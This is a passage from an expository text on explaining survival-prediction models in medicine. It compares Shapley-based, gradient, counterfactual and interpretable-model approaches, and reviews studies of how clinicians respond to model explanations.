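A specialist clinic for older patients might use a reference group like the one in the last row. Age would then have no share in the explanation, because everyone in the group is over 70. Each row is correct, but a clinician who sees "age: 0" without knowing the reference group could easily conclude that age does not matter.

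Correlated features create another choice. Suppose the model uses age and nodes but not retirement. Half of the reference group are over 70 and retired, half are younger and working, and all have clear nodes. Their average survival is 75.8 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for a retired patient over 70 with clear nodes.

The program can fill in each missing feature independently of the others. This creates some patients who are over 70 and still working, and age receives all 4.2 points. Alternatively, the program can fill in only values that occur together. Retirement then implies that the patient is over 70, so age and retirement receive 2.1 points each, although the model doesn't use retirement. Langbein and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for log hazards. Under the second method, a feature with no effect in the model can receive a share, and that share can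 even appear to change over time. Filling in values independently describes the model more faithfully but relies on its predictions for unrealistic patients.

Krzyziński and colleagues tested SurvSHAP(t) on 1,000 simulated people. One feature had an effect that reversed over time, three had constant effects and one was noise. In the forest, the reversing feature's share was clearly positive for part of the follow-up and negative for another in 95 per cent of people. This never happened in the Cox model, as expected. But in the forest the noise feature's share also changed sign in 48 per cent of people, and the shares of the constant-effect features did so in 13 to 27 per cent. A small share that crosses zero is therefore weak evidence of an effect that changes over time.

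The paper that introduced SurvSHAP(t) compares feature-importance rankings from SurvSHAP(t) and SurvLIME with those of a fitted Cox model on two simulated datasets. The average rank correlations were 0.92 and 0.75 for SurvSHAP(t), and 0.76 and 0.45 for SurvLIME. Utkin and colleagues report that SurvBeX does better than both. As with prediction methods, new explanation methods tend to perform best in the papers that introduce them.

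### Using a network's gradients

Computing Shapley values requires running the model many times, which is slow for large networks. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) uses gradients instead. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when an input changes slightly, and deep learning software computes gradients during training.

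The plain gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in a feature, not how much the feature contributes to the prediction. In the one-unit network, both gradients are zero for a younger patient with clear nodes, because a small change in either feature does not activate the unit. Yet changing both features fully would triple the hazard. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value quickly estimates its contribution, but wrongly treats the survival function as a straight line.

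Integrated gradients adds up each feature's effect on the prediction as the inputs change from a baseline patient's values to the real patient's. The baseline is often zero for every input, which makes sense for images, where zero is a black pixel, but not for a blood test, where zero may mean severe illness. The paper's own method, GradSHAP(t), therefore averages the results over baseline patients drawn at random from the data, which approximates the Shapley values. In the paper's tests, it ran much faster than SurvSHAP(t), especially with many features, and ranked features almost identically.

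Explanations computed from a trained network's gradients can reveal limits in its design. In data with an effect that reversed over time, the gradients showed the reversal in Cox-Time and DeepHit but not in DeepSurv, which assumes proportional hazards.

The same paper also explains a DeepHit network that uses four clinical and genetic features and a microscope image to predict survival with glioma, a brain tumour. For a 43-year-old man, a mutation in an IDH gene raised predicted survival at all times, though by less at later times. The image lowered it throughout. The program could highlight the cells that contributed to the lower prediction, but it could not identify which property of those cells mattered.

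### The smallest change that would improve the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes how a patient's features would have to differ for the prediction to improve by a set amount. *Counterfactual explanation of machine learning survival models* (2020) defines that amount as a required gain r in the mean time to the event. The program looks for an altered patient c that is as close as possible to the real patient x, by minimising

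max(0, r − (mean time for c − mean time for x)) + C · distance(c, x)

The first term falls to zero once the gain reaches r. The constant C sets how heavily the program penalises large changes.

The invented Cox model gives a simple example if the target is five-year survival instead. For the 74-year-old's predicted survival to exceed 0.70, the nodes would have to be clear, which gives 0.72. Being 70 or younger would give only 0.64. Node status is therefore the more important feature here, but the patient cannot change it.

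Langbein and colleagues' 2024 review objects that the method uses mean survival time, which is hard to estimate when many patients outlive the study and which doctors use less often than medians or survival at a set time. The review also objects that the method does not limit how many features change, check that the altered patient is plausible or handle categories such as tumour type. The original paper illustrates the method with a patient who took one tablet and would supposedly have done better on three. The review calls this causal reading highly questionable, since the model has learned only how outcomes differed between patients.

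Progress since then has been slow. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), which develops counterfactuals for sensor readings from machines, still describes the approach as relatively underexplored in survival analysis.

### Interactions

An ordinary Shapley value divides the effect of a combination of features among those features, so the user can't see that there was a combination. SurvSHAP-IQ, the method in Langbein and colleagues' 2026 paper, gives pairs of features a separate value. For the 74-year-old, compared with the single reference patient, it would report −8.4 points for age, −16.0 for nodes and −4.4 for the pair, again adding up to −28.8.

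By the earlier comparison of scales, the pair's share would be zero for log hazards. On the survival scale, it would change from −4.4 points at five years to +7.3 at twenty. The ordinary Shapley values vary less in this example, with nodes receiving about 63 per cent of the total on each scale.

The researchers tested the method on ten simulated formulas for the hazard, from a plain Cox model to one with curved effects and an interaction that changed over time. They used the true formulas first, to separate errors in the explanation from errors in a fitted model. On the log-hazard scale, SurvSHAP-IQ recovered the terms of formulas in which only a single feature's effect changed over time. But when an interaction changed over time, one of its two features also appeared to have a changing effect, although that feature's separate term in the formula was constant.

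An exact calculation is practical for up to about ten features. With more features, the program has to sample combinations, and the most accurate approximation was unstable when it used only 64 combinations.

### Repeated measurements

A patient with regular blood tests has many values for each feature, and a doctor may want to know which measurement mattered and when. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) divides time into intervals and gives each combination of feature and interval a Shapley value. Filling in missing values is harder here, because a random value can produce an impossible history, such as a marker that jumps up and down between visits. One version, Temporal DynSHAP, fills them in with a linear model that predicts each measurement from the previous ones. Another, Kernel DynSHAP, draws values from other patients without regard to the history.

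A simulation of 2,000 patients used four features: a biomarker that changed gradually, a treatment that started partway through, a fixed risk factor and pure noise. Knowing how the data were generated made it possible to calculate reference Shapley values for two trained networks, DySurv and Dynamic-DeepHit. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of each method and, for comparison, of random numbers.

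| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Kernel DynSHAP | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random numbers | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

Temporal DynSHAP halved the error on DySurv, but on Dynamic-DeepHit it did no better than random numbers by this measure. Its average absolute error there was lower than theirs, at 0.013 against 0.020. The test also favoured the temporal version, because the reference values were also computed by filling gaps with realistic histories. A user with a new network would not know in advance which version to trust.

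*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) reduces the computation by working in two stages. It first treats each measurement's whole history as one feature and discards the unimportant ones. It then splits the remaining histories into shorter and shorter intervals wherever the importance is high. This took 41 to 80 per cent less time than an existing method, WindowSHAP. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that the first stage could discard a measurement that matters only briefly.

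Nguyen and Guilloux tested DynSurvX on simulated patients whose event occurred when a hidden risk score crossed a threshold. From the formula for the score, they calculated how much each measurement contributed at each time. These contributions are not Shapley values, so only their general pattern can be compared with DynSurvX's explanations. Of the three prediction models, CoxSig predicted best, and the explanations for it came closest to the true pattern. Those for Dynamic-DeepHit placed too much weight on recent measurements, and those for DySurv spread importance too widely. They note that when a model predicts poorly, nobody can tell whether a wrong explanation comes from the model or from DynSurvX.

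On real data from patients with breast cancer, the three models were about equally accurate, but their explanations differed. Dynamic-DeepHit relied mostly on two tumour markers, CEA and CA15-3. CoxSig also gave some weight to age, while DySurv emphasised CEA and spread the remaining weight over several fixed features. A patient's explanation could therefore depend on which of the three models the hospital used.

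### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

Different methods can give different explanations of the same model's prediction for the same patient, even without sampling error. The table shows what three methods would report about the nodes of a patient over 70 with positive nodes in the one-unit network. The SurvLIME entry assumes that the program weights all four combinations of age and nodes equally and uses the reference patient's hazard as the baseline.

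| Method | Question it answers | Factor for positive nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve | How would the hazard change if only the nodes were different? | 3.0 |
| Shapley value of the log hazard | What is the nodes' average share over both orders? | 1.7 |
| SurvLIME | Which Cox model best imitates the network here? | 1.4 |

The network triples the hazard only when both risk factors are present. The ICE curve assigns the full factor of 3 to the nodes, and would do the same for age. The Shapley value splits the effect equally, assigning each a factor of about 1.7, and 1.7 × 1.7 is about 3. SurvLIME's two factors multiply to only 2.1 because no Cox model without interactions can fit all four combinations. A display labeled only "importance of nodes" could show any of these values.

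Explanation methods also disagree on data from real patients. For the Cox model of heart failure, Krzyziński and colleagues found that SurvLIME most often ranked blood sodium as the most important feature, while SurvSHAP(t) most often ranked age first. Permutation importance supported age, but it is also a post-hoc method with its own weaknesses. SurvSHAP(t) and GradSHAP(t) give similar rankings because they estimate the same quantity, so their agreement does not independently confirm either one.

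Sampling adds further variation. A program can work through all 1,024 subsets of ten features, but seven blood tests in ten time intervals make 70 features and more than a billion trillion subsets, so any program has to sample a tiny fraction. SurvLIME draws its artificial patients at random, so a second run may give somewhat different coefficients. Running the explanation several times would show this variation, but not the differences caused by the choice of method or reference group.

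The survival scale can also make a constant effect look as if it fades. In the Cox example, positive nodes receive 18 points at five years but only 3 once the reference patient's survival has fallen to 0.05. The shrinking benefit of the IDH mutation in the glioma patient may partly be due to this.

### Can an explanation show that a prediction is wrong?

Ghassemi et al. and Babic et al. both objected in 2021 that post-hoc explanations do not show whether a particular prediction should be trusted. The Shapley example supports this objection. Suppose that only 35 per cent of patients like the 74-year-old survive five years, rather than the 51 per cent the model predicted. The shares for age and nodes would still be 11 and 18 points and would still add up, because they divide the model's prediction whether or not it is accurate. An explanation can therefore look complete and medically sensible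 even when the prediction is wrong.

The objection is less convincing when the doctor has information that the model lacks, as with the patient who had recovered from a minor stroke. But the oncologist could not correct the prediction by adding back the share for other illnesses, because a factor's share can differ from the effect of changing it. Even in the simple Cox model, positive nodes have a share of 18 points, while changing them to clear raises predicted survival by 20. Running the model again without the stroke would give the corrected prediction more directly.

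Defenders reply that these methods are mainly useful for finding faults in the model as a whole. Langbein and colleagues recommend their gradient methods for debugging and improving models, and warn against drawing causal conclusions from them. In the simulation where the treatment helped early and harmed late, for example, the curves revealed a fault that did not show up in the Brier scores. The researchers knew the treatment's true effect because they had written the simulation. A hospital would see only that the two models disagreed, and would have to compare the survival of treated and untreated patients, preferably in a trial, to find out which was right.

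The UK liver score offers some practical support for this reply. The comparison that exposed its implausible predictions for patients with cancer was in effect an ICE curve. The check required no access to the model's internals, so anyone with a working copy could have done it before the score went into use. But someone has to choose the right feature to vary, and an averaged curve can miss a fault that affects only a small group.

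A post-hoc method can also imitate the whole model. SurvNAM, another extension of SurvLIME, fits a readable model in which each feature has its own curve and the curves add up to the log hazard. These curves may misdescribe the black box if the imitation is poor. In their 2024 review, Langbein and colleagues ask why one wouldn't use the readable model instead of the black box when the imitation is nearly perfect.

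## Can a survival model be built so that its reasons can be read?

Developers can avoid the need for a separate explanation by restricting a model to a form that people can read. They might limit a decision tree to a few questions or show each feature's effect as a single curve. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models, and that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute.

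### The argument for readable models

Part of the argument is that an explanation faithful to the black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong for some patients. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, the user cannot tell which predictions belong to the other 10 per cent.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not predict less well, contrary to common belief, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in predictive performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find mistakes in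 the data, then correcting them. Neither example involves survival data, but the neutral benchmark of 34 survival datasets described earlier gave a similar result.

A limited dataset is not enough to identify one best model, so many models with different structures predict almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that the larger the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. An accurate, readable model is therefore likely but not guaranteed.

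If a tree that splits on tumour size and another that splits on tumour grade predict equally well, a doctor has different reasons for the same prognosis and cannot tell from the data which tree is better. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But doctors who choose a model because it matches what they already believe are less likely to discover their mistakes by using it.

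### From a short tree to the patient's notes

A single survival tree is the simplest of these designs. Each leaf holds the Kaplan-Meier curve of the past patients assigned to it. The invented tree below splits patients by whether their lymph nodes are positive, then splits the node-positive patients by whether the tumour is larger than 30 millimetres.

| Leaf | Past patients | Five-year survival |
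|---|---|---|
| Clear nodes | 200 | 0.80 |
| Positive nodes, tumour 30 mm or smaller | 110 | 0.66 |
| Positive nodes, tumour larger than 30 mm | 90 | 0.49 |

Suppose a new patient has positive nodes and a 42-millimetre tumour. In the matching leaf, 9 of 90 patients died in the first year, 13 of the 78 still under observation died in the second, and so on:

S(5) = 81/90 × 65/78 × 51/60 × 42/48 × 35/40 = 0.49

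The standard error is about 0.06, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.60. The clinician could write in the notes:

"The estimated five-year survival is 49% (38 to 60%) because nodes are positive and the tumour is 42 mm. The estimate is based on 90 earlier patients with positive nodes and tumours over 30 mm. The model does not use age or other illnesses."

A doctor who reads this later can check both facts and see what the estimate leaves out. The word "because" refers to how the model reached its estimate, not to the biology of the cancer. The interval is somewhat too narrow, since the algorithm chose the splits using the same patients.

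The tree is clear but crude. Its prediction drops by 17 percentage points if a tumour measures 31 millimetres instead of 30, although two scans of the same tumour might differ by that much. A patient with one positive node gets the same curve as a patient with twenty. More splits would make the predictions change more gradually, but each extra level can double the number of leaves, from at most eight in a tree three questions deep to as many as 64 in one six questions deep. Each path through the deeper tree is still short, but few people could keep the whole tree in mind or notice that two distant branches contradict each other.

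### Finding better short trees

Most programs build a tree greedily, choosing the best split at the top and never reconsidering it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Sparse Survival Trees*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, instead search for the tree with the lowest value of

integrated Brier score + λ × number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it lowers the Brier score by more than 0.01. The program avoids trying every tree by ruling out whole families at once. Suppose the best tree so far has a total score of 0.20. If the finished leaves of a six-leaf tree already contribute 0.15 of error, the penalty of 0.06 brings its total to at least 0.21. Splitting the other leaves further can't bring the total below 0.20, so the program discards the tree and every tree that could grow from it.

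The program can search faster by using a random survival forest's errors to estimate how well any tree could do on a group of patients. In four tests, this shortened the search by 40 to 95 per cent without changing the quality of the result. The forest is a black box, but it is used only during the search, and the readable tree makes its predictions without it. Finding the best tree up to six questions deep took about 37 seconds for a dataset of 500 heart attack patients. With more than 100,000 records, the search did not finish within its one-hour limit.

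Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with other models on five datasets about subjects such as cancelled subscriptions, loans and machine maintenance, but none about patients. By the Brier score on new records, the single tree beat a forest on all five, the Cox model on three and boosted trees on two. The forest might have done better with other settings. On the maintenance data, for example, the tuned forest had only 50 trees, each at most three questions deep, while the single tree could go to five. The researchers write that it is unclear whether sparse survival models can match black boxes.

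In *Optimal Survival Trees*, Huisman, van der Linden and Demirović (2024) also find provably optimal trees and report accuracy on new data similar to that of the best existing methods. The trees in both papers are guaranteed to be optimal only on the training data, so they may not predict better for new patients.

Another way to keep a tree short is to combine several variables in a single question. Body mass index, for instance, combines weight and height, so a tree that splits on it needs fewer questions than one that splits on the two separately. Schlender, Bosman and Alderliesten (2026), in *Evolving Features vs Evolving Entire Trees with GP for Interpretable Survival Analysis*, construct such features automatically. Their program starts with a population of random formulas, recombines parts of the better ones and favours formulas that are both accurate and short. It can also evolve the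 whole tree in the same way.

The table gives the concordance index on held-out patients in two breast cancer datasets. All the trees are at most three questions deep.

| Model | GBSG | METABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree, original features | 0.643 | 0.606 |
| Optimal tree, original features | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| Random survival forest | 0.668 | 0.630 |
| Greedy tree, constructed features | 0.684 | 0.657 |
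| Optimal tree, constructed features | 0.672 | 0.649 |
| Evolved tree | 0.676 | 0.661 |

With the original features, a short greedy tree scored about 0.025 lower in concordance than the forest, and the optimal tree, built with Huisman and colleagues' method, narrowed that gap in only one dataset. Constructed features raised concordance above the forest's. But Schlender and colleagues report the best of many evolved models, apparently judged on the same test patients, which inflates the scores in the last three rows.

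Greedy trees can fail when two conditions matter only in combination. In a simulation in the same paper, survival depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held. Neither condition separated the patients alone, so the greedy algorithm started with a worse split even when it had the right numerical features. Its integrated Brier score was 0.096, compared with 0.074 for the true groups. The optimal and evolved trees found the true groups every time. On the breast cancer data, greedy trees did about as well as the others once they had constructed features, so this kind of interaction may have mattered little there.

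Constructed features can make a tree simpler but its questions harder to interpret. Doctors know what a high body mass index means, but a question such as "is age × nodes ÷ receptor level above 12?" has no clinical meaning until someone works one out. A tree with such questions might be hard to explain to a patient even if it has only eight leaves.

### One curve per feature

An additive survival model keeps the Cox formula but gives each feature its own curve:

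h(t|x) = h0(t) · exp(g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … )

The user reads each curve to see how the feature changes the log hazard. If a patient's age adds 0.4, a low body mass index adds 0.3 and good kidney function subtracts 0.1, the total is 0.6 and the hazard is exp(0.6) ≈ 1.8 times the baseline. The clinician can name each contribution, as with a Cox model.

*SurvNAM* (Utkin, Satyukov and Konstantinov, 2021) learns the curves with a separate small network for each feature and trains all the networks together. The curves imitate a black box, either for all patients or only for those similar to one real patient. One version adds a penalty that removes unimportant features, which helps when there would otherwise be dozens of curves to read.

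Evidence on the accuracy of additive survival models is mixed. The additive Cox model was among the best for concordance in the neutral benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tried a different additive model, whose software had no settings to tune. It slightly outperformed their tree on the subscription data, did far worse than a single Kaplan-Meier curve on two datasets, and produced errors on the other two. Results that poor suggest a problem with the software or how it was used, rather than a loss of accuracy from limiting the model to effects that can be drawn as curves.

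Correlated features make the curves misleading. Suppose two kidney markers almost always rise together. A model that adds 0.5 to the log hazard for each makes nearly the same predictions as one that adds 2 for the first and subtracts 1 for the second. The second model's curves would make a high value of one marker look protective. A plain additive model also cannot represent the earlier one-unit network, in which positive nodes mattered only for patients over 70. A developer can add a surface for that pair of features, but each surface is harder to read than a curve.

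### Networks that reduce to formulas

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network also learns curves but can combine them in several layers. Each connection has its own adjustable curve, and the units only add up their inputs. CoxKAN, which Knottenbelt and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the weighted sum in the Cox model with such a network. After training, the program removes connections that contribute little and replaces the remaining curves with familiar functions, such as a square root. Schlender and colleagues object that the resulting formula approximates the trained network and has not itself been fitted to survival data.

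Mastroleo, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *SurvKAN*, add time as an input, so that the effects of features can change during follow-up. For the 686 women with breast cancer in the earlier forest example, the simplified network gives

log h = 0.68 · time − 0.05 · age + 0.06 · size + 0.38 · (grade II) + 0.30 · (grade III) − 0.30 · (progesterone receptors) + 0.37 · (no hormone therapy) + 0.65 · √(3.07 · nodes + 2.88) − 2.01

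The square root means that the first few positive nodes raise the hazard sharply and later ones add less. This shows clearly how the model uses node count, whereas the forest's output included no reason for its scores for women with 26 and 36 positive nodes. But a clinician could not enter a patient's values directly, because time runs from 0 to 1 instead of in months, and the clinician would need to know the scale of every other input.

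The formula also gives grade II tumours a larger coefficient than grade III tumours, which is odd because grade III tumours are more abnormal. Mastroleo and colleagues write that the model correctly identifies grade as a risk factor, but they do not discuss the order. Grade is correlated with node status and receptor levels, so those features may account for part of the extra risk of grade III. Because the formula is readable, a doctor can see the problem and ask about it before using the model.

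On the METABRIC data, the formula is shorter:

log h = 1.73 · time + 0.26 · chemotherapy + 1.29 · sin(0.61 · age − 0.78) + 0.28

The model's positive coefficient for chemotherapy makes the treatment look harmful. Mastroleo and colleagues explain that doctors give chemotherapy to patients with more severe disease, so the coefficient reflects severity, not the effect of the drugs. The sine wave describes risk that rises in middle age and then levels off. It is only a convenient shape, and it would eventually turn downwards for patients much older than those in the data.

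In both formulas, time has a term of its own, so the ratio between two patients' hazards stays the same over time. The simplified models therefore have proportional hazards, the assumption that SurvKAN was meant to remove. An effect that changed over time would need a term combining time with another feature. Several such terms, or curves inside other curves, would soon make the formula too long to read.

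Averaging the published results over ten datasets gives SurvKAN a concordance index of 0.711, compared with 0.705 for DeepSurv, 0.701 for a random survival forest, 0.697 for CoxKAN and 0.696 for the Cox model. The forest had the best average integrated Brier score of the five, at 0.143, followed by SurvKAN at 0.145. These tests show no clear loss of accuracy, but they used only five random splits per dataset, and most differences were well within the margin of error. The accuracy figures are for the trained networks. Mastroleo and colleagues give none for the short formulas, so readers can't tell how the simplification affects accuracy.

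### Answering with similar patients

Other models justify a prediction by pointing to past cases. A kernel survival model gives each past patient a weight between 0 and 1 for similarity to the new patient, and then calculates a weighted Kaplan-Meier curve. Suppose the six patients from the first survival table, A to F, have weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4. At A's death in year 1, the total weight at risk is 3.0 and A accounts for 0.1 of it. C's death in year 3 removes 0.8 of 2.4, and D's in year 4 removes 0.2 of 1.6:

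S(4) = 2.9/3.0 × 1.6/2.4 × 1.4/1.6 = 0.56

The prediction is higher than the unweighted estimate of 0.42 because E, the most similar patient, was still alive after five years. A clinician can look up E's record and judge whether the comparison is fair.

In deep kernel survival analysis, which Chen describes, a neural network learns how similar patients are to one another. A later version, survival kernets, scales to large datasets and lets the user interpret predictions in terms of clusters of patients. The list of similar patients is evidence for the prediction, but how the network computes similarity may be as hard to understand as the workings of any other neural network. Two patients with very different ages and tumours could still receive a high similarity weight.

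Rudin also uses similar cases to answer the objection that some data, such as images, have no readable model of equal accuracy. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. Because these comparisons produce the prediction, they are not an explanation added afterwards. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

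This answer is weaker for survival models that use slides and scans, so the objection still applies to them. Birdwatchers know which parts of a bird distinguish species, so they can check the network's comparison. But a pathologist who sees that a patch of tumour resembles one from a patient who died early would not know whether the network had matched the shape of the cells or the staining. The bird network also chooses among known species, whereas patients with similar tumours can survive for very different lengths of time.

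### Fitting a readable model to a forest

A developer can also train a forest first and then fit a readable model to its predictions. The forest predicts a five-year survival probability for every past patient, including those who were censored, so the developer can fit an ordinary regression tree to those probabilities without a special method for censoring.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of imitating or summarising a forest on 67 real datasets and 11 simulations. No method was best for every purpose. The study covered forests that predict a number or a category, not survival outcomes.

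| Method | What the user reads | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| SLIM | A short tree with a regression formula in each leaf | Closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of 28 datasets with numerical outcomes |
| inTrees | A list of rules taken from the forest's own trees | Closest on average across 39 datasets with categories |
| Artificial representative tree | A new tree built to resemble the forest's trees | Most compact, often with only three or four splits |
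| Most representative tree | The forest's most typical tree | Closest to the forest's use of features, but with up to 671 splits |

Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a model can match a forest's predictions without using the same features. In one simulation, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, but the features it used had low similarity to the forest's, so it would have been a mistake to read its rules as an explanation of the forest's predictions.

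Rudin describes a prominent example of this mistake. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in their model and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that imitates the score can use race even if the score itself does not. She suggests calling such models summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

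The problem disappears if the hospital discards the forest and predicts with the readable model, because that model's reasons are then the actual reasons for the predictions. Its accuracy on real outcomes then matters more than its agreement with the forest. For numerical outcomes, SLIM also had the best average rank for this accuracy, ahead of a single tree trained directly on the outcomes. But that tree had no regression formulas in its leaves, so SLIM's advantage may come more from its formulas than from imitating a forest. A hospital considering this approach for survival would need to compare the imitating model with an equally short tree trained directly on its patients' data.

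## What do clinicians do with the explanations they are shown?

A readable model, or a faithful explanation of an opaque one, helps patients only if clinicians make better decisions with it. Researchers have measured whether clinicians like an explanation, understand it, trust the model more and make better decisions. These effects are easy to confuse. A doctor can like a chart, misread it and follow a wrong prediction with more confidence than before. The interviews for the oesophageal cancer tool showed only the first effect, that clinicians want explanations.

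Most of the experiments concern diagnosis, drug doses or alarms. The main exception is a lung cancer study published in *Nature Medicine* in September 2026.

### Oncologists and the I3LUNG models

The European I3LUNG project aims to predict how patients with advanced lung cancer will fare on immunotherapy, which gives only 20 to 30 per cent of patients a long-term benefit. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, report on 2,396 patients from six centres. Their main models cover the 2,075 patients with stage IV disease and use nine routine facts: sex, smoking, performance status, two blood results, the tumour marker PD-L1, and whether the cancer has spread to the bones, liver or brain.

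The researchers trained the models on 1,550 patients from five centres. They tested them on another 274 from the same centres and on 251 from Chicago, which had supplied no training data. The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC).

| Outcome | Simpler model, same centres | Deep network, same centres | Simpler model, Chicago | Deep network, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at 24 months | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
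| Alive at 6 months | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Disease control | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

With routine data, the deep network did about as well as the simpler models at the original centres. Most results were weaker in Chicago, where patients also lived much longer (a median of 22 months, compared with 12.5). However, a Cox model ranked survival times almost as accurately there, with a concordance index of 0.65, compared with 0.66 in the first test. A random survival forest and a boosted model performed no differently from the Cox model, so the researchers reported only the Cox results. Adding scans and pathology slides to the simpler models improved cross-validation results considerably but did not reliably improve results for the test patients.

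Twenty oncologists then tried the tool on 100 of the test patients. Ten were lung cancer specialists, and the others were general oncologists or doctors in training. One specialist and one non-specialist assessed each patient, giving 200 assessments. The doctors first saw the clinical data, with a scan or slide if there was one. They predicted whether treatment would shrink the cancer or keep it stable, and chose one of five survival ranges, from under 6 months to 24 months or more. They then answered again after seeing the models' predictions and charts from SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values.

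| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for disease control | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy for disease control | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Correct survival range | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| Agreement between the paired doctors on disease control | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between the paired doctors on survival | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with disease control for whom the doctors predicted it. The agreement figures are kappa statistics, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

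These gains look less impressive beside simple baselines. Treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who predicted control for everyone would also have had an accuracy of 0.65. The published figures imply that, before seeing the tool, the doctors recognised roughly three in ten of the patients whose cancer progressed, and about one in four afterwards. Much of the gain in sensitivity therefore came from predicting disease control more often. Prelaj and colleagues value that gain because it means overlooking fewer patients who might benefit from immunotherapy. For survival, picking one of the five ranges at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

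The closer agreement between doctors is also hard to interpret, since two doctors who follow the same wrong suggestion agree with each other. The doctors as a group adopted 74.5 per cent of the tool's correct suggestions about disease control. Even with a chart of the tool's reasons in front of them, the specialists followed wrong suggestions nearly as often, in 72.2 per cent of cases. The non-specialists followed wrong suggestions in 63.6 per cent of cases, but the difference between the two groups may be due to chance, because each had only ten doctors.

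The study cannot show what the explanations contributed, because no group saw the prediction without the SHAP charts. It also had no group that reviewed the cases a second time without the tool, and a second look alone might have changed some answers. The doctors saw a logistic regression for disease control and a Cox model for survival, both of which have coefficients that a clinician could have read directly. The results may therefore not apply to opaque models such as a forest or a deep network. Prelaj and colleagues plan a randomised trial of the tool.

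### What an explanation adds to a prediction

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare a prediction shown with the explanation to the same prediction shown alone. The clinical experiments that do this involve tasks other than predicting survival.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a computer's advice, which came as a result only, a result with SHAP, or a result with a clinical explanation. They accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than in either other form. Doctors who accepted more of the advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction. Clinical explanations might therefore help a hospital get doctors to use its software, but accepting the advice helps patients only when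 the advice is right.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Some cases came with an AI suggestion, and others with a suggestion plus a chart of important features. The suggestions changed the doses considerably, but the chart made no further difference. Because no one knows the best dose in such cases, the experiment measured how much the doctors were influenced, not whether their doses were right.

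Accuracy is easier to measure in diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans unaided, then with an AI prediction, then with a map of the image regions that contributed to the prediction. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and the map added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

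The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half saw only the model's ratings, and the other half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

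*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several kinds of data, counted correct and incorrect advice separately. The table lists its results with the others.

| Measure | Prediction alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid dose for sepsis, ml per hour | 90 | 85 |
| Neurosurgeons' accuracy, per cent | 87.7 | 88.5 |
| Gain in diagnostic accuracy in the *JAMA* trial, points | 2.9 | 4.4 |
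| Correct advice followed, per cent | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Wrong advice overridden, per cent | 40.0 | 37.7 |

The last two rows suggest how an explanation can improve average results without improving judgement. Participants followed correct advice more often when it came with an explanation, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. If a model is usually right, following it more often raises accuracy, so a short argument for trusting the model might have the same effect.

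Some studies have found larger benefits. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes one experiment in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples, and another in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so anything that made people more willing to follow it would have looked helpful.

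### When the model is wrong

The *JAMA* trial also tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. The researchers trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these models highlighted features such as low bone density, which a clinician could in principle have recognised as irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia.

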